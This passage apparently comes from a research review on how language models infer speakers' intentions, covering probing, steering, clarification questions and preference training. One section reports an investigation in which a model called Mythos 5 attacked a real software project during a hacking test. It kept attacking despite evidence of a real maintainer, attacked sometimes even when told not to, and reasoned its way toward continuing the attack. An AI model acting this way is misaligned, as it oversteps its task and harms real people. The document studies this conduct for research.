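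Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested models with fixed answers at every stage, comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the two possible locations in 192 versions of 12 false-belief stories. They found none of the stories in OLMo 2's training data, though the data may have contained similar ones. They also varied the order in which the stories mentioned the locations, so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first or the last.

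In half of the versions, the main character sees the object being moved and so has a true belief about where it is. A model that always chose the original location would pass the false-belief versions and fail these. The final sentence also varied between "David goes to get the wine from the" and "David thinks the wine is in the". The largest OLMo 2 base model gave the right location this often:

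| What David knows | "David goes to get" | "David thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| He missed the move | 83% | 98% |
| He watched the move | 75% | 35% |

The word "thinks" pushed the model towards the original location whether or not David knew the object had moved. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often say "thinks" when the belief may be wrong, and that the model had learned this association. They produced a similar shift in a smaller OLMo model by taking the difference in its internal activity between the two wordings and adding it to that activity. The word has a similar but much smaller effect on people's answers. A model tested only on false-belief scenarios worded with "thinks" would appear to have nearly perfect theory of mind.

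Rivière and colleagues found another weakness in a smaller OLMo 2 base model, with 13 billion parameters. When Marta had moved the wine herself and they asked where she thinks it is, the model tended to choose the original location. It could usually identify where the wine was at the beginning and end of the story, but not who had first put it in place. The model seems to have learned several partly reliable clues about beliefs rather than a consistent way to track who knew what.

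Both research teams found that success on false-belief tasks appeared during pretraining, long before any feedback, but only in the larger models. After the later training stages, Rivière and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly in the hardest case, when David missed the move and the sentence did not say "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues' largest model improved little on false beliefs and became clearly worse on true beliefs. Better understanding of what David knows should have helped with both, so the change in that model looks more like a stronger tendency to choose the original location.

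Across the 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, versions trained to follow instructions were somewhat more accurate overall than base models and less affected by whether the word "thinks" was present. This suggests a real but modest improvement, though preference training can't explain all of it because some of these versions were trained only by imitation. Versions trained further for reasoning were also more accurate overall than base models, but they depended more heavily on the word.

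Results on giving instructions are mixed too. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) tests a "director" model that gives instructions to a "builder" model. Imitation training often made the director slightly worse, and DPO brought its performance back up with some kinds of builder. As a builder, GPT-5.4-mini could already extract usable instructions from obscurely worded ones without special training. The director's preference data came from another model, so the experiments provide little evidence about human approval.

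Rewards for correct answers may improve models more than imitation does, at least on harder questions, but two papers reach different conclusions. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that such rewards beat imitation by about ten points on questions about what one person believes another believes, but had no advantage on simpler questions about a single person's belief. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that small models trained this way do not gain an ability that carries over to other tests. Neither paper's rewards measured whether anyone liked the answer.

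Models can also improve without further training. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that models do better when the prompt includes theories of how people imply things. GPT-4 similarly improved when given examples of step-by-step reasoning. In both cases, the models must already have had the ability in some form. *PUB* (2024) reports that instruction training helped small models most, while large base models did about as well as their instruction-trained versions.

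On this evidence, models learn much of their ability to infer what people mean by predicting text, and feedback does not create it. Later training mainly makes the ability easier to bring out. Feedback probably also improves it, especially in smaller models, but the largest gains appear on the test that is worst at distinguishing better inferences from better-sounding explanations.

### Following a gaze or a pointing finger

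In the story about Nate, the text says what his wife is pointing at. The infants in Baldwin's experiments had to see for themselves what the speaker was attending to. Tests of models that accept images come closer to the infants' task, and the models do much worse on them.

In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a man at a table looking at one of several objects, then asked models which one he was looking at. GPT-5.2 was right 64 per cent of the time with two objects and 31 per cent with four, compared with 50 and 25 per cent for guessing. People scored 94 and 76 per cent on similar photographs from a pilot study.

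The researchers then had the man face one object and move only his eyes to look at another. When there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object he was facing more often than the one he was looking at. Its answers did not reliably change with where his eyes were pointing. In everyday photographs, people often face what they are looking at, so a model could do well without using the eyes.

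Zhang and colleagues planned their main analysis in advance and used 16 different prompts. They also checked other explanations for the gap between models and people. People could solve the task at the same image resolution, sharper images didn't help GPT-5.2, and explaining how to do the task made almost no difference for most models. The main photographs show only one man, but the pilot study used two women and found a similar gap.

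Li and colleagues tested whether models could tell what a person was pointing at in images taken from that person's viewpoint, as smart glasses would capture them. People answered 95.9 per cent of the questions correctly. The best commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7 per cent, and guessing would have scored about 30 per cent. Models often chose something close to the hand or something that stood out, much as MacLean and Hare's apes were drawn to the food nearest the experimenter's hand. Some questions also required reading a label or knowing what an object was for, so not every mistake was a failure to see where the finger was pointing.

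Training on suitable examples helps models interpret both pointing and gaze. After Li and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on simulated images of pointing, its score on real photographs rose from 58 to 72 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained a specialised gaze model on some of their photographs, and its accuracy when the head and eyes pointed in different directions rose from 16 to 34 per cent. Neither improvement required rewarding the model for human approval. Before this training, the models had probably seen too few images in which only the direction of the eyes or finger revealed the answer.

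## Do models act on what they have understood?

In most tests of inference, researchers ask a model directly what a speaker means. In conversation nobody asks this, so the model has to use the speaker's intent in its reply without being told to. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure both what the model infers and how it replies.

### Reading an intent from a model's activity

Kwon, an independent researcher, made both measurements on the messages about the birdhouse and 59 other objects. A language model processes a message in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Kwon took the list at the end of the message, just before the model would start its reply, and trained a linear probe on it. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the message as "recognition"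 if the total is above a threshold and "criticism" if it is below. Such a simple calculation can't do much inference, so if the probe succeeds, the model has probably already made the inference itself.

With so many numbers and only 120 messages, a probe could also succeed by chance or by picking up on particular words. Kwon therefore wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. Kwon also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and none of them got more than 61 per cent right. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the real probe was right 74 per cent of the time at layer 6, 94 per cent at layer 18 and 100 per cent at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, the probe was always right even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main experiment therefore suggests that the model computes the intent over successive layers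 and doesn't just pass on telltale words.

Only the senders who wanted criticism gave an instruction ("be blunt"), so the probe might have been detecting instructions. Kwon tested this with new messages in which the senders who wanted recognition gave one too, such as "please just celebrate this with me". At its best layer, the probe was still right at least 95 per cent of the time in each of four models, compared with 69 per cent for a classifier given only the words.

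In a harder version, the sender never mentioned a preference. Saying that an object was a birthday present for the sender's mother implied that the sender wanted appreciation, and saying that it was going into a portfolio implied that they wanted scrutiny. The probe was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time across the six models, and the word classifier 65 per cent. But birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe may have been detecting mood. To check, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages alone and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 83 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would score 50. This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-3B represents an unstated intent separately from the mood of a message, but weak evidence that Llama-3.1-8B does.

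### What the models replied

Kwon then used a list of typical phrases to classify the first 40 tokens of each reply. A reply counted as honouring a wish for recognition if those tokens acknowledged the object without offering feedback, criticism or help. Three people, including Kwon, checked 60 replies without knowing how the model had produced them, and the list's classifications matched the majority judgement 88 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model honoured the wish, first by default and then after Kwon altered its activations.

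| Model | By default | With altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models' replies did depend on what the sender wanted, though much less reliably than the probe's answers did, so Kwon's description of these models as discarding the intent is too strong. When senders asked for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models offered feedback 77 and 80 per cent of the time, about twice as often as when senders wanted recognition. Llama-3.1-8B offered feedback 68 per cent of the time when senders asked for criticism and 43 per cent when they wanted recognition.

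Some of the feedback classed as unwanted may also have been welcome. One message reads "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", and some people who wrote that would be glad of a suggestion. The messages had no real senders, so Kwon had to judge which reply was correct. The gap was smaller when the sender only implied the wish.

Larger models showed little of it. A seventh model, Qwen2.5-32B, honoured the wish 78 per cent of the time, and the probe of its activations was 99 per cent accurate. All seven models date from around 2024. Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on the strongest current models, because it requires access to their activations.

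### Turning up the intent

If a model has the right information but doesn't use it, strengthening that information might improve its replies. Researchers do this by steering, which means finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a feature and adding more of it while the model writes. Kwon first used the usual direction, the difference between the average activations for the two intents, but adding it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Using the probe's weights as the direction, at a later layer, worked better. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding this direction at half strength raised the rate of honoured wishes from 65 to 82 per cent, and full strength raised it to 98 per cent. At one and a half times full strength, the replies became incoherent.

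At full strength, the numbers added in these interventions were as large overall as the layer's average activations. Random directions of the same size had some effect too, and the strongest of them almost matched the direction Kwon tested. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B on 24 messages, and it offered feedback 17 times when pushed towards criticism and three times when pushed towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference from any of 48 random directions was 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding differences were 16 and 15.

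Steering also made the models less helpful to people who wanted criticism. When Kwon steered the models towards recognition on these people's messages, the two smaller Qwen models offered feedback only 7 and 12 per cent of the time. Without steering, these models had distinguished fairly well between the two kinds of sender, but now they praised nearly everybody. So their scores of 98 and 95 per cent don't mean they were using the sender's intent better. Llama-3.1-8B still distinguished between the two, offering feedback to 42 per cent of those who wanted it and 15 per cent of those who didn't.

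Kwon argues that the direction still represents intent and is not just a switch for feedback, because it is almost perpendicular to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. On that view, steering made the models represent every sender as wanting recognition, and this overrode the sender's actual words. This is plausible, but it means that the experiment imposed one intent on every message. To show that models follow people's wishes better when intent has more influence on their replies, a researcher would have to amplify whichever intent the model had detected and find that feedback rose for one group of senders and fell for the other.

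Kwon found that telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering. With this instruction, the model responded with recognition in 93 per cent of cases where the sender wanted it. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65 to 45 per cent, seemingly because it prompted the model to help.

The results carry over only partly to other intents. When some senders wanted to vent and others wanted a problem solved, Qwen2.5-3B withheld advice from 70 per cent of those who wanted to vent, and Llama-3.1-8B from 88 per cent. In a third set of messages, which only implied whether the sender wanted support or help, the probe identified the intent correctly 71 to 86 per cent of the time, but steering worked no better than steering in random directions.

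### Judgement and action in stronger models

Researchers can compare what a model says about an action with what it does, even without access to its activations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project unrelated to the test, while describing the project's maintainer as simulated.

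The researchers recreated the situation without internet access. They took a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the attack.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. So it was judging what the people who set the test had meant it to do, as well as what would cause harm. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models they compared often attacked in situations where the models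 said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

This gap is less clear-cut than it looks, because asking a model about harm directs its attention to harm. A model busy with a long task may never consider it. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Kwon's probe found the intent in the model just before it replied, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues show only that a model could reach the right judgement if asked. The gap also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

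Mythos 5's judgement also shifted as it worked. In the runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and the model became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had found supported this. Its arguments were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI system, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every argument that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". In these runs, the model's judgement moved towards what the task seemed to require, so the model was not simply ignoring a settled judgement.

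The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. That may reflect better training, but its reasoning also mentioned a possible alignment test more often, so it is harder to predict how the model would behave when it doesn't suspect one.

### Asking before answering

Asking what someone means is part of what linguists call grounding, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three ways of grounding: asking what someone meant, acknowledging what they said, and asking a follow-up question to learn more.

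"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compares how often people and GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions, ask for clarification and acknowledge what the other person has said. It uses 300 written conversations in which one person was teaching, supporting or persuading another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Its messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to do any of these three things. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28 per cent of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11 per cent. People asked for clarification in 3 per cent, and GPT-3.5 never did.

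To find out whether training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate good answers and then on preferences, using DPO. They measured how often the model used each type of response, such as acknowledgement or clarification, and how well its timing matched people's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. People's agreement with each other on this scale ranged only from 30 for acknowledgements to 48 for clarification.

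| Emotional support conversations | People | Mistral after imitation | Mistral after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 28% | 20% | 16% |
| Acknowledgements | 13% | 12% | 19% |
| Requests for clarification | 3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Agreement on follow-up questions | 36 | 18 | 15 |
| Agreement on acknowledgements | 30 | 27 | 19 |
| Agreement on clarification | 48 | 12 | 10 |

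Preference training made Mistral's timing worse for acknowledgements, requests for clarification and one other kind of question. Only that other kind became less common. The model used acknowledgements and requests for clarification more often, but in the wrong places. The margins of error for the two versions overlap. Stronger evidence comes from ten saved versions of the model, across which agreement tended to fall as preference training went on, though all ten came from a single training run. In a separate set of Llama models, trained on real human feedback, the average rate fell by 7 per cent with reinforcement learning and 12 per cent with DPO.

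One likely reason is the preference data. In the collection used for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred examples contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. That collection is synthetic, so it doesn't directly record what people like. But a person comparing two single replies also has some reason to prefer the one that answers immediately, because a good question helps only later in the conversation.

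*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations with chat models. The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, while users clarified in 6 per cent of theirs. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent in a collection of conversations where a person played the assistant, though the tasks there were somewhat different.

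The researchers also built a test from 1,740 real opening messages from users. A model should ask a question if the message needs one and answer if it doesn't. Seven models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time when one was. The newest of them was OpenAI's o3-mini, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

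Some of these failures are questionable. The test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarification, but many people would be happy with a list of common causes. Shaikh and colleagues chose the messages with a model trained to predict, from the message alone, whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. That model scored only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, which had no training for this, scored 0.51. So a model that doesn't request clarification may have failed to detect that anything was unclear, which would be a failure of understanding rather than action.

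A small Llama model, told to ask a question whenever the forecasting model's prediction called for one, scored 54 per cent, more than any of the seven models scored alone. Telling a model to ask more questions in general works less well. Given such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42 per cent of its messages, 1.5 times as often as people did, and often at different points.

### Why the gap opens

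Kwon says the intent is present several layers before it affects the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there barely changed the replies, while steering at layer 28 made all of them follow the wish. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached 99 per cent at layer 10, but steering had a clear effect only from layer 14.

This describes where the intent takes effect better than it explains why the effect is weak. Kwon acknowledges that information the models do use may show the same delay, and did not test any for comparison. Kwon also did not look for the delay in Phi-3.5-mini or Mistral-7B, which mostly followed the sender's wish. Llama-3.1-8B has 22 more layers after layer 10, which leaves plenty of room to use the intent. In Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction closed most of the gap without any change to the network.

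Another possibility is that training has rewarded a habit that competes with the intent, such as offering help, answering at once or finishing the task. This would explain why a vague reminder to think about the sender made Qwen2.5-3B offer more feedback. It also fits the finding that preferred answers rarely contain questions. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model complete its task. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

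If they are right, the habit that overrode Mythos 5's judgement had little to do with approval. A hacking challenge has a definite solution, so a developer can reward success without asking anyone's opinion. Unrequested feedback is also an odd way to seek approval, because it annoys the person who receives it. However, a rater who didn't write the message might consider it helpful.

Habits like these may also begin before any feedback. Shaikh and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because the text they learned from contains so many examples of people following instructions. Kwon examined the base models' activations but not their replies, so the experiment can't show whether preference training widened the gap, narrowed it or had no effect.

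A model may also give the intent too little weight against other influences. This fits the replies of the three weaker models, which leaned towards what the sender wanted but often went the other way. It also fits the behaviour of Mythos 5, which carried on despite 16 pieces of evidence about the maintainer but stopped in 22 of 25 runs when given an outright prohibition. In a wider set of 100 simulated challenges, when Mythos 5 and two other models abandoned an attack, the main reason they gave was that it was impractical rather than harmful.

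Habit and a lack of weight are compatible explanations, because training could strengthen the habit while leaving the intent with little influence on the replies. Together they explain more of the evidence than a delay between layers does, at least where the model has noticed the intent. Researchers could test training's role by giving Kwon's messages to an open model whose developers have released a version from every training stage. If the replies depended less on the sender's intent after preference training than before it, while the probe stayed accurate, the rewards would be the likely cause. If the base model's replies already depended only weakly on the intent, preference training would merely have failed to correct a habit the model had learned from text.

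## Can feedback be read as evidence of what a person wants?

Preference training usually turns people's approval into a score and trains the model to raise that score. A model could instead treat approval as evidence of what a person wants, and try to provide that. This is closer to how people seem to expect a pupil to take their praise.

### Praise as a message

A dog owner who wants her dog to walk to the house along a path and stay off the flowerbeds might give it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. The dog will learn the route if it takes each biscuit to mean "yes, that way". But if it only wants biscuits, it should keep going back to walk the same stretch, because the biscuits stop once it reaches the house.

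Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which of these dogs people have in mind when they teach. They showed 39 people a virtual garden of nine tiles and 24 dogs, each of which took a single step. People responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The participants also said whether a dog would welcome various mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by praise twice. Thirty-six of them created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat. In one loop, which ran up the path, through the flowerbeds and back to the start, rewards exceeded punishments by an average of 1.2, on a scale where treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1.

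Because people might think of a biscuit as an incentive and of praise as a message, the researchers repeated the experiment with 40 people who could give only physical feedback, such as a rub or a shock, and 40 who could use only words. The type of feedback made almost no difference, as 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created loops.

In later experiments, 540 people taught a virtual dog or child controlled by one of six learning programs. Four of the programs tried to maximize reward, while two used the feedback to work out which route the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that interpreted the feedback went on to finish the route reliably. The reward-maximizing programs tended to stay on the path collecting praise, and there was no sign that their teachers cut back the praise in response. In simulations, these programs could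 learn the whole route from a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the goal and punished wrong steps.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate, but they have stronger evidence that people design poor incentives. A teacher could also create a loop that lets the learner keep collecting praise by failing to foresee it. In the first experiment, 15 people broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Neither theory had predicted the second pattern. Whether people are communicating or designing incentives badly, a learner that only accumulates praise can fail to learn what its teacher wanted.

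People who receive feedback also seem to look for a message in it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

A chat model trained on single replies has little opportunity to earn approval by repeating the same step. The risk is greater if a developer adds up approval over a whole conversation. A user who says "great start" about an outline probably means "carry on", but a model rewarded for each such remark could learn to keep producing outlines.

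### A game in which only one player knows the goal

The assistance game is a formal description of a machine that tries to do what a person wants without knowing at first what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward:

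R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. The full definition also specifies how actions change the world, how likely each starting state is, and how much less later rewards count than earlier ones.

The robot gets no reward for approval itself, so a thumbs-up matters only as possible evidence about θ. Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither is rewarded directly for doing so.

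Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each only 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

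In a game where a robot must learn what a human wants from her actions, those actions are partly messages, and the robot does best if it interprets them that way. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games and applied it to larger ones. In the solutions, the human still taught through her actions, and the robot obtained more of what she wanted by interpreting them as teaching.

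An assistance game describes the right goal but gives less guidance on how to train for it. A developer can't score a chat model on θ, which represents what the user wants, because only the user knows it. The best solutions also assume that the human and the model can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Steiner's objection applies too, since picking out the human already requires reference.

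### Choices as clues

To learn about θ, a machine needs some idea of how people's wants lead to what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for many kinds of behaviour:

P(c | r, C) = exp(k × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(k × r(ψ(c′)))

The person picks option c from a set of options C, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ translates an option into something the machine might do, and r is the reward the person has in mind. The number k (β in the paper) measures how reliably people pick the best option, and at k = 0 they choose at random. The machine then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of the person's choice under each r by how plausible that r seemed beforehand.

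With two replies to choose from and k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Standard preference training therefore already treats raters' choices as evidence. But it usually fits one set of scores instead of keeping several possible sets, and it assumes that raters choose by how good a reply is.

The formula is more useful when the options are not obvious. If someone tells a robot "Do not go into the water," the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that, so the robot should infer that they want it to go somewhere. Grice described this kind of reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that for language their formula is equivalent to a standard mathematical model of pragmatic inference.

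People reward and punish according to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues read a punishment as "I would have preferred what I expected". By the same reasoning, a thumbs-up means that a reply was at least as good as the user expected, and the user may not have expected much. The type of feedback a person chooses is also informative. A user who closes the chat could have corrected the model instead, and may have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

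Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested this kind of reasoning on real people's advice. In their game, 99 participants guided tourists who were choosing mushrooms. The guides knew how much each colour and pattern was worth, and could either name a mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one, or give the value of one feature, such as blue. Each tourist would visit the patch in view and sometimes, afterwards, one or three patches the guide had not seen. Guides mostly named a mushroom when there was only one patch and described a feature when there were more. This made sense because, in simulations, descriptions were much more useful in those unseen patches.

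The researchers then gave all 2,772 pieces of advice to several programs. One interpreted the advice literally. The others were pragmatic listeners, which inferred what values would have led a guide to choose it. The table shows the average value of the mushrooms each program would pick in other patches; a perfect chooser would average 1.75. It also shows how much value each program lost over 25 choices while it kept learning by trial and error. A program without advice lost 12.14.

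| How the program interpreted the advice | Value per choice | Value lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| As meant for one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| As meant for four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knowing the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Inferring the number from the advice | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Programs that tried to infer why the guide had said something did better than one that took the advice literally, but much of the benefit depended on making the right assumption about the guide. The program that always assumed the guide had one patch in mind gained only 0.04 more per choice than the literal one. The program that had to infer the number of patches slightly outperformed the one that knew it, apparently because people did not follow the researchers' theory exactly. Ordinary conversation would be much harder to interpret, because in this study the guides picked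 their advice from menus and the researchers had told the programs what every phrase meant.

### How much one approval reveals

The same reasoning applies to the short story. Suppose a model thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the writer wants criticism and a 0.3 chance that the writer wants praise. It sends a flattering reply, and the writer approves. If writers usually approve only of what they wanted, the chance of approval might be 0.1 for a writer who wants criticism and 0.9 for one who wants praise. Bayes' rule gives:

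P(wants criticism | approves) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

The model should now think that the writer probably wanted praise. But people often like flattery even when they asked for something else. If a writer who wants criticism would still approve with probability 0.7, the result is:

P(wants criticism | approves) = (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.64

The same approval now reveals very little about what the writer wants. The table extends the example to a second flattering reply, assuming that each approval depends only on what the writer wants.

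| Probability that the writer wants criticism | If approval follows the want | If people like flattery anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 70% | 70% |
| After one approval | 21% | 64% |
| After two approvals | 3% | 59% |
| After one disapproval | 95% | 88% |

Even when people generally like flattery, disapproval of it is informative. A model that treats feedback as evidence should therefore learn more from the few users who object to being flattered than from the many who don't, while a model that only counts approvals would learn more from the many.

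The calculation depends on accurate assumptions about people. Suppose people like flattery, but the model assumes that their approval depends only on what they want. After two approvals, it will assign a 97 per cent probability to the writer wanting praise, although 59 per cent of writers who give those approvals want criticism. More feedback of the same kind would make the model more certain without making it more accurate. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that a machine with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

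Approval rates alone can't correct the mistake. In the example where people like flattery anyway, 76 per cent of writers approve of the flattering reply. The rate would be the same if approval followed what writers wanted and only 17.5 per cent wanted criticism. To tell these situations apart, a developer needs to know what some writers wanted from a source other than their ratings.

Assuming that people choose perfectly can also make their preferences harder to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning a person's preferences from a route she steered. It learned best when it assumed she was fairly reliable. When it assumed her moves were random, it learned nothing from them, and when it assumed they were perfect, too many different preferences predicted the same route for it to tell which were hers.

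### Judging a reply by what happens next

Most work on language models is less formal. Researchers delay the judgement until there is better evidence of whether the person got what they wanted, rather than modelling how that person's wants lead to their approval.

Clarifying questions are an obvious case, because they help only once somebody has answered them. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) trained small models on ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football". For each question, simulated users had different answers in mind. A model proposed several clarifying questions and a direct answer, the simulated users replied to the clarifying questions, and the model then answered each user. Training favoured the first response that led to the expected answer for the most users, preferring the direct answer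 in a tie.

The table shows how well the final answers matched what users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100, across 1,960 questions. The single-reply judgements came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating good questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
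| Asks, after single-reply judgements | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, after judgements of the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The judgements of single replies helped one model noticeably and the other two hardly at all, while judging the final answer helped all three. Flattery can't improve the judgement of a final answer, since the answer either matches what the user had in mind or doesn't.

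Some of the gain may have little to do with intent, however. Clarifying questions also improved answers where only one answer was correct, perhaps because the user's reply gave the model a useful hint. The models in the table asked a clarifying question every time. When Zhang and colleagues let a Llama 2 model decide whether to ask, its decisions matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random decisions. It was better at predicting when its own direct answer would be right. It had apparently learned when asking would improve its answers, which is useful but different from detecting that a person's meaning is unclear.

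*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to longer tasks. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with a hidden goal, such as writing a particular article, and continued the conversation after each possible reply. A reply's reward was the average score of the conversations that followed it. The score combined task success, a penalty for length, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

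One example shows how including later turns in the reward changes which replies training favours. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but also removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another asks what the user needs. A model rating helpfulness scored the complete code higher. When the reward measured only success at the task so far, both replies scored zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher only when the reward took later turns into account.

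The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in this way. Its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose to 16.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for the same model when told to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who each wrote a document with an assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

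The model also learned to ask for clarification too often. When answering questions about a passage, a task it had not seen in training, it did so in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But when the question was clear, it answered directly only 72 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for GPT-4o. The reward for engagement may have contributed, because a clarifying question keeps a conversation going even when it is unnecessary.

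Another approach, used in *RLHS* (2025), has evaluators judge advice from a model acting as a consultant after they see a simulation of its consequences. If the model told a writer that a weak story was ready for the magazine, the writer would rate that advice after seeing the simulated rejection. Across three consulting tasks and experiments with people, this training left users better off than training on immediate feedback did, and they remained highly satisfied.

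Hindsight is most useful where raters can't see what a model has done, as with Lang and colleagues' software installer, because the consequences may expose a hidden failure. But it measures what benefits a person better than what they meant. A proud writer who only wanted somebody to notice the achievement might, a year later, be grateful for criticism, even though it was the wrong response to their message. The simulated consequences could also be wrong, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture a long chain of causes.

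### Explanations, corrections and later satisfaction

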